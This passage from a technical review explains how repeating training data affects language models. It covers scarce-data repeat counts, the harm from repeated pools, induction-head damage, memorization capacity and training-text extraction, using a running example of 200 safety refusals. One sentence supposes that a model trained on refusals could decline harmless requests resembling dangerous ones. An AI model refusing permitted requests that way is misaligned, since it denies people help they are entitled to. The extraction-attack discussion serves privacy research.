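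In the formula that *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) proposes, the overfitting term depends on the size of the model and the number of unique examples, but not on the number of passes. More passes therefore lower the loss to a floor and don't make it rise again, as they can in some other formulas with an overfitting term. The formula also accounts for the price of data, and the best plan shifts toward smaller datasets and more passes as new examples become more expensive.

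### Repeating only the scarce part

These experiments repeated the whole corpus. A developer short of one kind of text usually has plenty of others, and can repeat only the scarce text. Sedova and colleagues studied this case in more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. The scarce text was German, French, Swahili, mathematics, Wikipedia or scientific papers, in sets of at least 10 million tokens. They mixed it with English web text that never repeated, varied the scarce text's share of the mixture, and measured the loss on held-out text of the same kind as the scarce text.

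The best repeat counts reached 15 to 20, several times the older rule of four passes. They rose with the length of the run, and reached about 30 for the smallest sets in a mixture with two scarce sources. Developers do not need to find the exact optimum, because a wide range of repeat counts gave a loss at least as low as the best one achievable with 10% less computing power.

Larger models overfit sooner but still did better. With 100 million German tokens making up 20% of the mixture, the larger models' loss on held-out German eventually rose, while the smallest models' loss was level or still falling. Before that rise, the larger models had reached a lower loss than the smaller ones ever did. The largest model in the German runs averaged 38.8% on a set of German tests with only 50 million unique German tokens, while the smallest averaged 38.6% with a billion. The larger model had also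 trained on about five times as much text overall, most of it English, so its advantage did not come from size alone.

A developer may also be able to enlarge the scarce set by accepting slightly worse examples. To test this, Sedova and colleagues ranked web text by quality and trained models of about 100 million parameters on different slices of it, again mixed with ordinary text. The top 1% contained only 26 million tokens. After 30 billion training tokens, the best model using that slice had a loss of 2.80, compared with 2.33 for the best model using the much larger slice between the 90th and 99th percentiles.

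Repetition explains the difference. When the sets were all cut to about 130 million tokens, so that each repeated equally often, the highest-quality text gave the lowest loss. A narrower slice (the 95th to 99th percentiles) also beat the broader one early in training, before the sets had repeated much. With ten times as much text in every slice, the narrower slice stayed ahead for the whole run. Higher quality therefore helps more when there is enough good text to avoid heavy repetition.

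### What the fresh text adds

The effective-data formula for a mixture has two parts. If h is the share of scarce text and D_total is the number of tokens in the whole run, then

D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + τ × (effective data from the scarce set)

where τ is the value of a scarce token relative to a fresh generic one. The value of the scarce set levels off, but the generic part keeps growing for as long as training continues.

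If the 10 million scarce tokens from the earlier table make up 5% of a run of 4 billion tokens, they get 20 passes, worth 118 million fresh scarce tokens. At 15%, they get 60 passes, worth 157 million. Tripling the share therefore gains 39 million effective tokens but displaces 400 million generic ones. By this formula, it is worthwhile only if one scarce token is worth more than ten generic ones. The full law of Sedova and colleagues includes a small penalty for a high share, which further weakens the case for a large h.

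They fitted the law to the first half of their runs, then tested it by using it to choose shares for the second half. In the median case, the chosen share wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with the best share, while a formula that counted repeats as fresh text wasted 88%. Like the 2023 formula, though, the law cannot predict a rise in loss during a run with a fixed share, because both parts of the effective data only grow.

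One reason generic text can keep a model from overfitting a scarce set of a different kind of text is that it limits which parameter changes reduce the loss. When a model trains only on the scarce set, a change that helps it recite one document lowers the loss even if it makes every other prediction slightly worse. When most of each batch is fresh text, the same change raises the loss on the rest of the batch, so the next updates tend to reverse it and keep changes that help with many texts.

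*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) includes a small mathematical model in which the task is to estimate 400 coefficients from noisy measurements. The generic data follow one set of coefficients, and the scarce data follow a slightly different set. A first fit recovers the generic coefficients almost exactly, and a second fit estimates the correction that the scarce data require. With fewer than 400 scarce measurements, many different corrections match them perfectly, including their noise, and the fitted correction can be worse than a random guess.

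Adding generic measurements to the second fit reduces this error. The first fit already predicts them well, so they are evidence that the correction should be close to zero. Including them suppresses much of the correction that only fits noise, but also shrinks the real correction somewhat. In the model, the benefit outweighs the harm when there are some scarce measurements but not too many.

The same thing happened in language models. Kotha and Liang trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million were unique tokens of mathematics, code or instruction following. The standard method put all the generic text first and the scarce target text at the end. They also tried mixing generic text into the last stage, and shortened the first stage to keep the total amount of training the same. The loss on held-out target text fell, even though the last stage now resembled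 the target less. The standard method would have needed 1.09 to 1.87 times as much target data to match the best mixtures. Code benefited least, probably because the generic text contained almost no code.

In tests on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, mixing general instruction data into fine-tuning on web navigation raised accuracy by up to 4.5%, and mixing general text into training on Basque raised accuracy on Basque questions by up to 2%. Unlike in the smaller experiments, the mixed runs took more updates than the unmixed ones, so part of these gains may come from extra training.

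Weight decay barely helped the language models and was a poor substitute for fresh text, although in the mathematical model a well-chosen penalty on large corrections worked better than adding generic data. The language model result seems to conflict with the 70% reduction that Lovelace and colleagues found, but the likely explanation is the length of training. Weight decay acts a little at each update, and their models trained on repeated text for a whole pretraining run, whereas the last stage here could be a few dozen updates.

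### Early repetition and late repetition

Fresh text is most plentiful during pretraining, which suggests repeating scarce data then instead of saving it for fine-tuning. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Monti and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using three specialized datasets of about 300 million tokens each, covering music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs. Some billion-parameter models were pretrained on 200 billion tokens of general text alone. For others, one of the specialized datasets made up between 0.1% and 5% of the pretraining text. All the models were then fine-tuned on the specialized dataset alone, until further passes stopped lowering the loss on held-out text from that dataset.

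At a 5% share, a model saw the specialized set about 33 times during pretraining, but during fine-tuning, the loss on held-out text began to rise after roughly five passes. Models that had already seen the music set 33 times overfit less during fine-tuning than models seeing it for the first time. At the same training loss, they had a lower loss on held-out text. They also started fine-tuning closer to the target, so they needed fewer passes and lost less of their general knowledge.

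Seeing specialized data during pretraining lowered final held-out loss by only 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. But models that saw this data only in fine-tuning needed 1.4 to 1.75 times as much pretraining to reach the same loss. On proofs, a 1-billion-parameter model with early exposure beat a 3-billion-parameter model without it. Early exposure helped most when the general pretraining text contained little similar material. In a separate test on English-to-Japanese translation, the benefit grew from about 2% to about 5% as the researchers removed ordinary Japanese text from pretraining.

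Their law for overfitting treats held-out loss as the training loss plus a gap:

held-out loss = A × T^(−a) + C + G × T^b

T is the number of pretraining tokens so far. The first two terms are the loss on the specialized training text, which keeps falling. The last term is the gap between that loss and the loss on held-out text, which keeps growing. At first the training loss falls faster than the gap grows, and later the reverse is true, so held-out loss falls and then rises. C, G and the two exponents depend on δ, the specialized set's share of the mixture. For the gap, the exponent is

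b = δ × b_s + (1 − δ) × b_g

where b_s, for the specialized text, is positive and b_g, for the general text, is negative. More general text therefore slows the growth of the gap.

The researchers fitted the law to runs with shares of up to 5%, and it correctly predicted that a run with a 10% share would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens. That is about 23 passes over the specialized set, close to the best repeat counts that Sedova and colleagues found in their mixtures. For shares up to 10%, b stayed below 1, so the gap grew more slowly than the number of passes. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated the whole corpus, the damage grew faster than the number of passes. The two groups measured overfitting differently, but this contrast is what one would expect if fresh text limits overfitting.

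Mixing general text into fine-tuning was less effective than early exposure. With general text as 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning data, models without early exposure overfit more slowly, but their loss on held-out music was still higher than that of models with early exposure. Kotha and Liang got a similar result for two of their three kinds of data when they moved part of the target set into the first stage of training. For instruction following, this more than doubled the benefit of mixing in generic text, but it added nothing for code.

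A repeat count that is safe in one setup can be harmful in another, partly because the number of updates in a pass can vary widely. Kotha and Liang found that models tolerated up to 32 passes over the target data, even with all of them at the end of training. Their 4 million target tokens fit into a single batch, so 32 passes took only 32 updates. The limit in fine-tuning was about five passes, but five passes over 300 million tokens took roughly 1,400 updates.

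The advice to start early can fail for very small sets when pretraining is long. Baek and colleagues also tested the music set cut to 30 million and 3 million tokens. After 40 billion tokens of pretraining, early exposure helped at every size. After 120 billion or more, early exposure to the smaller sets helped less and sometimes hurt, because even a small share meant many repeats. At a 0.1% share of 200 billion tokens, a 3-million-token set appears about 67 times.

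The 30-million-token music set worked better when it was introduced late in training. The researchers took a model trained on 180 billion tokens of general text and gave the music set a 1% share of the last 20 billion tokens, or about seven passes. After fine-tuning, this model did better than those trained with any share the researchers had tried from the start. One of those shares, 0.1%, also gave about seven passes, so fewer repeats alone don't explain the advantage. The model still overfit the 3-million-token set when it was introduced late, because a 1% share of the last 20 billion tokens again repeated it about 67 times.

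The set of 200 refusals is far smaller than any of these. At 40 tokens each, the refusals total 8,000 tokens. If they made up 0.1% of a 200-billion-token training run, each one would be repeated 25,000 times. To keep R near 20, the developer would have to limit them to less than one in every million training tokens.

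## What repetition costs the rest of the model

Experiments on scarce text usually measure the loss on more text of the same kind, so they don't show whether a model that has seen the same German pages 20 times gets worse at everything else. Other researchers have measured this by repeating a small part of the training data and testing the model on general text.

### The same share of repeats at different concentrations

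In the standard design, 90% of the training tokens are fresh and the other 10% come from a small pool of documents, each shown R times. In a run of 100 billion tokens, the pool could be 1 billion tokens shown 10 times, 100 million shown 100 times, or 10 million shown 1,000 times. All three runs have the same length and the same share of repeated text, so any difference in loss comes from how concentrated the repetition is. The pool is a random sample of the same corpus that supplies the fresh text and the held-out test text.

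*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced this design and found that repetition did the most harm at intermediate pool sizes and repeat counts. Showing a large pool a few times did little damage, as did showing a tiny pool many thousands of times. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was showing 0.1% of the data about 100 times. This raised its loss almost to that of a 340-million-parameter model, even though 90% of its training text was fresh. Leaving out the repeated text would have done much less harm.

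The number of showings (R) that did the most harm was lower for larger models. At 1,220 showings, models with 10 to 100 million parameters were harmed most and performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a billion-parameter model performed like one 0.8 times its size. At 122 showings, the harm was greatest at around a billion parameters. At the most harmful R, a 3% share of repeated text reduced a model's effective size by a factor of at most 1.15, while a 50% share made the 800-million-parameter model perform like one a tenth of its size.

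A simple calculation suggests why training can lead to such a bad result. Hernandez and colleagues put the typical loss per token at about 2.0 for a model with 800 million parameters and 2.2 for one with 400 million. Suppose the larger model memorizes the pool perfectly, but becomes only as good as the smaller one on everything else. Its average training loss is then

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is slightly better than 2.0. Gradient updates reduce the average loss, so they can favor memorization even when it damages general ability. With a 3% share, memorizing the pool would pay off only if the loss on everything else stayed below about 2.06 (2.0 / 0.97), which fits the much smaller harm at that share.

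### Double descent

Test loss normally falls as a model grows or trains for longer. Sometimes it falls, rises and then falls again, which researchers call double descent. Hernandez and colleagues saw this within single training runs when 90% of the tokens were repeats and R was between 100 and 10,000. With 50% repeats, the loss plateaued for a long time instead of rising.

The usual explanation is that a model with barely enough capacity to fit all its training data can do so in only a few ways, and these also fit the accidental details of individual examples. A much larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find one that also works on new data.

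The amount of data can produce the same effect. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on datasets of increasing size. Test loss rose as the dataset approached the amount of information the model could store, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model without room to store every example separately has to learn what the examples have in common.

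In the 90/10 experiment, the model memorizes only the pool of repeated documents. Hernandez and colleagues found that the harm peaked at about the point where training loss on the pool approached zero. A developer can therefore track loss on the pool separately and treat a fall toward zero as a warning that general performance may be suffering.

### Damage to copying and induction heads

Repetition disproportionately damaged the model's ability to copy text from earlier in the same document. Attention heads are the components of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern that has already appeared. Suppose a story contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "Durs" and "ley". When "Durs" appears again, an earlier head has already marked "ley" as the token that followed "Durs". The induction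 head uses that mark to raise the probability of "ley". This works even for names the model never saw in training, so it is a general skill that doesn't depend on stored text.

To test copying, Hernandez and colleagues measured loss on 11 consecutive copies of the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. With 3% repeated data at the worst R, some models copied only as well as models a third of their size, although their general loss was no worse than that of models 1.15 times smaller. In two-layer models trained on 50% repeated data, the loss did not fall from one copy of the paragraph to the next. Repetition also lowered scores on a direct test of induction heads, which checks whether heads attend to the right earlier token in random sequences. With 3% repeated data, the average drop was equivalent to a 32% cut in model size.

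The damage could be severe even on single words. For the last three appearances of "Potters" in the paragraph, a one-layer model trained without repeats gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot", while a similar model trained with 10% repeats gave it less than 4%. One-layer models copy by a simpler method than induction heads, so the damage isn't limited to one mechanism.

Repetition does not always prevent this kind of attention from developing. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that repeating examples made the attention pattern appear sooner in an artificial recall task, but this result is for performance on the training data.

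The damage can also persist after fine-tuning. A model trained on 90% repeated data at the worst R performed like one 73 times smaller. Fine-tuning it on fresh Python code removed most of the disadvantage, but it still did worse than a model trained on Python from scratch, as if it were 1.6 times smaller.

### Measuring the harm in wasted computing power

Hernandez and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from that of training length. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with training lengths matched to model size. They trained six models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web text, again with 10% repeats. The basic runs used 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for minimizing loss with a given amount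 of computing power. Other runs used between 5 and 80 tokens per parameter.

The harm again peaked at a middle value of R. In the worst run for each combination of size and training length, the loss was 1.0 to 4.2% above that of a run without repeats. The smallest model did worst at about 1,400 showings of a pool of 50,000 tokens, and the largest at about 155 showings of 4.5 million tokens. Training for longer made little difference to the worst R. The fitted trend is

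worst R = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96)

where N is the number of parameters, so making a model ten times larger lowers the worst R about ninefold.

A rise of a few percent in the loss can represent a lot of wasted training. To measure it, Chudnovsky and colleagues asked how much computing power a run without repeats would have needed to reach the same loss. From their six basic runs without repeats, they fitted the formula

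L = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, at about six per parameter per token. The largest model trained on 6.9 billion tokens, so C was about 1.42 × 10¹⁹. The second term is then 0.56, and the predicted loss is 2.93.

With the worst R, the loss was about 0.65 above the floor of 2.365, or roughly 3.02. Solving the formula for C gives the computing power that a run without repeats would need to reach that loss:

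C = (664,700 / 0.65)^(1/0.317) ≈ 9.1 × 10¹⁸

This is 64% of the compute the repeated run used. Chudnovsky and colleagues report 67%, presumably from unrounded figures, which makes the compute-equivalent loss the remaining 0.33. A model with about 280 million parameters, trained on 5.6 billion fresh tokens, would have done as well as the repeated run.

The share of compute wasted is much larger than the 3% rise in loss, because 2.365 of the loss is a floor that no amount of compute can remove. The part that training can reduce rose by about 15%, and reducing it takes a lot of compute. If the repeated tokens had taught the model nothing, the compute-equivalent loss would have been about 0.10, their share of the training. It was 0.19 for the two smallest models and rose with model size. The exact values are uncertain, since the formula has three constants fitted to six runs, and a difference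 of 0.01 in the loss separates an estimate of 64% from one of 67%.

### The same peak in linear regression

Chudnovsky and colleagues show that a much simpler learner can produce the same peak. In their model, each example is a list of random numbers, and the correct answer is an exact weighted sum of all of them. The learner receives only the first m numbers in each list and estimates their weights by least squares, choosing the weights that minimize the total squared error on the training data.

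The numbers it can't see still affect the answers, and from the learner's point of view, their effect is noise. Across many different examples, this noise tends to cancel out. Copies of one example all carry the same noise, so it adds up instead, and the learner mistakes it for a real pattern. The expected test error is

H × (1 + tr[(U + rD)⁻¹ (U + r²D) (U + rD)⁻¹])

H is the unavoidable error due to the hidden numbers, and r is the number of copies. U and D are matrices that summarize the visible numbers in the unique and repeated examples, and tr adds up the extra error over all m directions in which the weights can vary. The harm comes from r², because the middle term would grow only in proportion to r if each set of copies were replaced with r different examples.

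The table gives approximate values for a learner that sees 100 numbers per example and trains on 9,000 fresh examples and 1,000 repeated ones.

| Different examples in the pool | Copies of each | Extra error (as a multiple of H) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

Each repeated example pulls the weights in one direction with a strength of about 100 per copy, and the fresh examples pull against it with a strength of about 9,000. Ten copies are too weak to overcome this. A hundred copies are slightly stronger than the fresh examples, and with a pool of ten repeated examples they distort ten directions at once. A thousand copies are much stronger than the fresh examples but distort only one direction out of 100, so the total harm is smaller.

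Simulations matched the formula, and the worst pool size increased as the learner received more of the numbers. This learner has no attention heads or layers, so the peak doesn't require anything specific to transformers, the type of network behind language models. The learner is still only an analogy, and these results don't show that the same process causes the harm in a real language model.

The formula also implies that repetition is harmless when H is zero, because the visible numbers then fully determine the answer and leave no noise to memorize. This may help explain an apparent exception in arithmetic. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (Charton and Kempe, 2024) reports on small transformers trained to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 67. With 600 million examples used once each, the models learned nothing. When 2.5 million examples appeared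 60 times each alongside 450 million used once, accuracy reached 68%. The linear model can explain why repetition does no harm in such a task, but not why it helps.

### Does the pool fill the model's capacity?

Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the harm peaks when the model can memorize the pool, but only by using a large fraction of its capacity. Later measurements of capacity make it possible to check this. Morris and colleagues trained models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The number of bits needed to memorize a pool is roughly its token count times the loss per token, in bits, that the model would have on the pool if it hadn't memorized it.

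| Parameters | Worst R | Tokens in the pool | Bits needed to memorize it | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million (Chudnovsky and colleagues) | 1,400 | 50,000 | 0.35 million | 0.3% |
| 344 million (Chudnovsky and colleagues) | 155 | 4.5 million | 19 million | 1.5% |
| 800 million (Hernandez and colleagues) | 100 | 100 million | 290 million | 10% |

The worst pools fill only a small fraction of the models' capacity. That fraction also varies more than thirtyfold, when it should be about constant if capacity determined the peak. Part of the variation arises because most of the smallest model's parameters are in the tables that convert between tokens and internal values. Without those tables, the shares for the two models from Chudnovsky and colleagues are about 2% and 3%, closer together but still small.

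Capacity is lower when a model sees each item fewer times. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and found that the models stored about two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only one after 100. At one bit per parameter, the pool for the 800-million-parameter model would take up 36% of that model's capacity, and the pool for the 344-million-parameter model would take up about 5%.

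A better explanation may be that the number of times the model sees each example limits memorization before storage capacity does. When the repeated share is fixed, a higher R means a smaller pool. The harm should therefore peak when R is just high enough for the model to memorize the whole pool, because that is the largest pool it can memorize. At a lower R it doesn't fully memorize the pool, and at a higher R the pool is smaller. Allen-Zhu and Li's results also suggest that fresh text raises the number of repetitions needed. When seven-eighths of the training text was unhelpful, models stored 20 times less of the useful information after seeing it 100 times, but only 1.3 times less after seeing it 1,000 times.

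If this explanation is right, the worst R should be close to the number of showings at which training loss approaches zero. An experiment in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough check. When the whole training set was repeated, training loss fell below 0.01 at 512 passes for an 80-million-parameter model and at 160 passes for a 200-million-parameter model. The trend from Chudnovsky and colleagues puts the worst R for these sizes at about 600 and 250. The pass counts and the worst R values are similar, and both fall as models grow, but the setups differ enough that the agreement could be partly luck.

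Storage capacity still appears to play some part. Jha and colleagues also tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many alternative blocks of parameters for each token. These models overfit sooner than ordinary models with the same amount of calculation per token. Their sensitivity to repetition followed their total number of parameters, including those idle for any given token. Many recent language models have this design, so they may tolerate fewer repeats than their calculation per token would suggest.

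A model can also learn something general from a document it memorizes. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports a small test on children's stories in which a model memorized its repeated stories almost perfectly, yet did better on new stories than a model trained without them. This comparison doesn't show that repeats are as good as fresh text. The paper's method reserves some neurons for memorizing repeated text. Switching them off after training removed much of the memorization, and the model still did about as well on new stories as one trained the ordinary way.

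### How far the results apply

The largest model in the 2026 experiment is tiny by commercial standards, and the experiment's trend can't be extended to very large models. At about 62 billion parameters, the formula gives a worst R of 1, meaning no repetition, and for larger models it gives less than one showing. Chudnovsky and colleagues take the trend as a sign that the amount a model can memorize grows faster than the computation it needs, not as an exact prediction. Hernandez and colleagues similarly extrapolated that only two showings would harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but they assumed a fixed training length much shorter than such models normally get.

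Chudnovsky and colleagues tested one type of model on one corpus, with repeats fixed at a 10% share and one run per setting. The repeated documents were exact copies, so the results may not hold for rewordings or near-duplicates. Both groups measured general performance by prediction loss, not by practical tasks. Their main results come from pretraining, whereas a model that loses instruction following during fine-tuning has already learned the skill.

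Training settings could change how much harm repetition does. Jha and colleagues found that strong dropout greatly reduced overfitting when they repeated the whole corpus, but made models worse when they repeated little. No method they tried fully matched training on fresh text. Raising weight decay as high as 0.4 had no clear effect, though Lovelace and colleagues found a large benefit at 1.0.

### Gains and losses on different tests

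Repetition can harm a model's general performance even while it improves the scarce subject. In the mixtures where 15 to 20 repeats were best, Sedova and colleagues measured the gains on held-out text from the scarce source, such as German. The 90/10 experiments instead measured loss on general text. Their repeated text came from the same corpus as the fresh text, so it added little to the billions of fresh tokens the model was already getting. In a mostly English mixture, however, repeated German pages may be the model's main source of German, so the same run can improve its German while making its English slightly worse.

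In the earlier test on four languages, sampling small languages more often throughout training helped Swahili and hurt English. Some of the damage to English probably came from having less English in the mixture, and that part would have happened even if all the extra Swahili had been new.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, separated these two causes by keeping the shares of specialized and general text fixed while replacing unique specialized text with repeats of a smaller set. When the specialized text was mathematics, using each example one, two or four times made little difference to the loss on scientific papers and news. When it was Wikipedia, the loss on held-out Wikipedia text rose sharply once examples were used more than twice. At these low repeat counts, repetition mainly raised the loss on the repeated subject.

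Jha and colleagues found something similar when they showed a model scientific papers or code up to 32 times. The loss on web text rose only when the repeated source made up at least half of the training data, and it did not rise at a 10% share. This is compatible with the harm in the 90/10 experiments because, according to the trend, the worst R for an 80-million-parameter model like theirs is about 600, far above their maximum of 32.

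For the 200 refusals, the risk to general ability depends heavily on whether the developer repeats them in pretraining or fine-tuning. In the 200-billion-token pretraining run, showing each one 20 times would make up so little of the text that, by the calculation that gave 1.98, memorizing them all could lower the overall loss only if it raised the loss on everything else by less than two millionths. If the refusals make up 5% of a fine-tuning set, memorizing them could raise the loss on everything else by much more and still lower the overall loss. The developer would need to test ordinary requests separately from refusals to see whether this had happened.

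## How repetition makes training text recoverable

A model that has memorized a repeated document may reproduce it for anyone who finds the right prompt. Researchers call recovering training text from a trained model "extraction". It can expose people's names, customers' messages or material the developer wants to keep secret, whether or not the repetition also damages the model's general ability.

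### Measuring extraction

The standard test, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues used, is to have a model continue a training text from its opening. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string extractable with k tokens of context if it follows some k-token passage in the training data and the model produces it when given that passage. The model picks its most likely token at every step, so the test involves no random sampling. Carlini, Lee and colleagues required an exact match over 50 tokens, which averaged 25 words in their data.

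A model can match its training text without having memorized it, for example by continuing a list of consecutive numbers. To control for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size, which had trained on the texts in question, completed 40%. A developer testing the 200 refusals needs a similar control, because a model could produce stock sentences without having memorized them from the refusals. The refusals are also only 40 tokens each, too short for a 50-token test, and a shorter test would count more chance matches.

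The result also depends on how much of the text the tester already has. The largest GPT-Neo model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the sample when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. A failed attempt therefore doesn't show that the text is absent from the model. But someone without the document can't supply its first 450 tokens, so the test can overstate what outsiders could recover.

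### Early evidence from duplicated web text

The first large studies used duplicates that were already on the web. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a 61-word passage about wedding designs that appeared 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original collection and two on versions with most duplicates removed. After one epoch of training, 1.9% of the tokens the first model generated without a prompt were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data, compared with 0.19% and 0.14% for the other two. Removing duplicates generally did not make the models worse at predicting new text, and sometimes made them better.

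Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models writing unprompted generated a string with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often, on average, as a string with one. The increase can be this large because the probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a string of 20 tokens, raising the probability of each from 0.60 to 0.85 makes the whole string about 1,000 times more likely.

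Extra epochs had a smaller effect than extra copies. Doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled how often a model regenerated its training strings, regardless of how many copies each string had. Doubling the number of copies would increase regeneration eightfold, assuming a simple power law in which ten times as many copies means a thousand times as much regeneration. One reason for the difference may be that extra copies raise a string's share of the training data, while extra epochs do not. The comparison is rough because strings with many copies on the web also differ in content from strings with one.

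Carlini and colleagues then measured prompted extraction for strings that appeared between 2 and 900 times. The share they could extract rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of copies doubled. It also rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. These percentages are for a sample chosen to contain many duplicates. The researchers estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorized at least 1% of its training data as a whole.

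Removing duplicates only partly prevented memorization. Among strings with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, a model trained on the deduplicated version completed 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for a model trained on the original. For strings with more than about 100 copies, deduplication didn't help, probably because the software had missed slightly different versions of the same text.

The number of copies also predicted recovery poorly in some cases. For T5, a family of models trained to fill gaps in text, strings with 138 to 158 copies were easier to recover than strings with 159 to 196. Many of the strings in the lower range were mostly blank space. To separate the effects of repetition and content, researchers have to choose at random which texts to repeat.

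### Hubble: texts inserted a known number of times

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment during pretraining. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination, they trained one model on web text alone and another with extra texts inserted, including book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and questions from standard tests. They removed web pages that already contained these texts, then randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions made up 0.08% of the tokens in the shorter runs and 0.016% in the longer ones, and did not harm the models' general abilities.

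On nearly all the tests, models trained on 500 billion tokens needed more copies of a text to reach the same level of memorization as models trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution, and conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. R alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a text will be recoverable.

Memorization also depended on when the inserted texts appeared in training. Six more models with a billion parameters were given the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. Memorization rose as the copies appeared, peaked when they stopped, and then faded. A model given the texts in the first quarter had forgotten them by the end, while a model given them in the last quarter had memorized more than one given them throughout. The researchers recommend using a larger corpus and placing sensitive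 text early in training.

Both recommendations have a drawback for a developer who repeats examples on purpose. The tests measured recall of the inserted texts, so they don't show whether a behavior learned from those texts would fade along with the wording. If it did, placing the refusals early in training would make their text harder to recover, but the model would also lose the behavior that the repetition was meant to teach.

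Larger models needed fewer copies. To detect even faint memorization, Wei and colleagues tested whether a model's loss on a text shows that the text was in its training data. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen text they inserted has a lower loss than a randomly chosen one they left out, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the scores for the models trained on 500 billion tokens.

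| Copies | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Exact recitation took more copies than a detectable effect on the loss. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a news passage had a clear effect on the loss. When the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and asked for the next 100, an effect appeared only at 16 copies.

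Attackers could learn more about a person when they already knew more. With the most context, attacks on the same model recovered personal details from the biographies with nearly 100% accuracy at 16 copies. Accuracy was much lower with only the person's name. Email addresses were easy to recover with every kind of prompt, but the model could give a person's long identification code only when the prompt contained the rest of the biography.

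Attackers could still recover the facts when the wording varied. When Wei and colleagues inserted differently worded versions of each biography instead of exact copies, an attacker who knew every other detail picked the missing one from a list 89% of the time, down from 100% with exact copies. An attacker who knew only the name did better with the reworded versions than with exact copies, at least for the larger model and at high repeat counts.

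Training on even one copy of a test question improved accuracy on that question in several tests, but accuracy on other questions from the same test rarely improved. One of the tests, WinoGrande, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. Models trained on one sentence of a pair did worse on the other than on sentences from pairs they had never seen. A model trained on refusals could fail in a similar way, by declining a harmless request because it closely resembles a dangerous one from training.

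The developer's 200 refusals are at much greater risk of memorization than Hubble's texts. If ordinary responses average 400 tokens and refusals 40, a refusal with 25 copies in the fine-tuning set appears about once every 1.5 million response tokens. In Hubble's shorter run, a text with 256 copies appeared once every 390 million tokens. Fine-tuning also comes near the end of training, when the model has little time left to forget. Its learning rate is usually lower than in pretraining, which would reduce the difference in risk, but probably not by enough to make 25 copies safe.

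### Why an accurate model may have to memorize

Suppressing all memorization could make a model worse at handling rare cases. Feldman (2019) argues this mathematically in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, using the earlier definition of memorization that compares a model's success on an example with and without training on it. In this sense, the model memorizes the right answer for the example, such as whether to refuse, and need not remember any wording.

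Suppose that 40 of the 200 refusals are the only examples of their kind. Twenty of these kinds are uncommon, and each will make up 1 in 200 future dangerous requests. The other 20 are so unusual that each will make up only 1 in 20,000. If the model learns the right answer for all 40, and applies it to new requests of the same kind, it will handle an extra 10.1% of future dangerous requests:

20 × 1/200 + 20 × 1/20,000 = 0.101

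Nearly all of the benefit comes from the uncommon kinds. But the developer has one example of each kind and can't tell the uncommon ones from the freak cases, so the only way to be sure of learning the useful ones is to learn all 40.

Feldman's main theorem generalizes this calculation:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency, among future cases, of a kind that appeared exactly once in training. In the example it is about 0.0025, and 40 × 0.0025 gives the same 10%. Feldman also works through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind, and each one the model fails to learn adds 0.47/50,000 to its error. With ten equally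 likely answers, a model that guessed on these examples would still get a tenth of them right. The added error would be

0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9 ≈ 7%

on top of a lowest possible error of about 15%.

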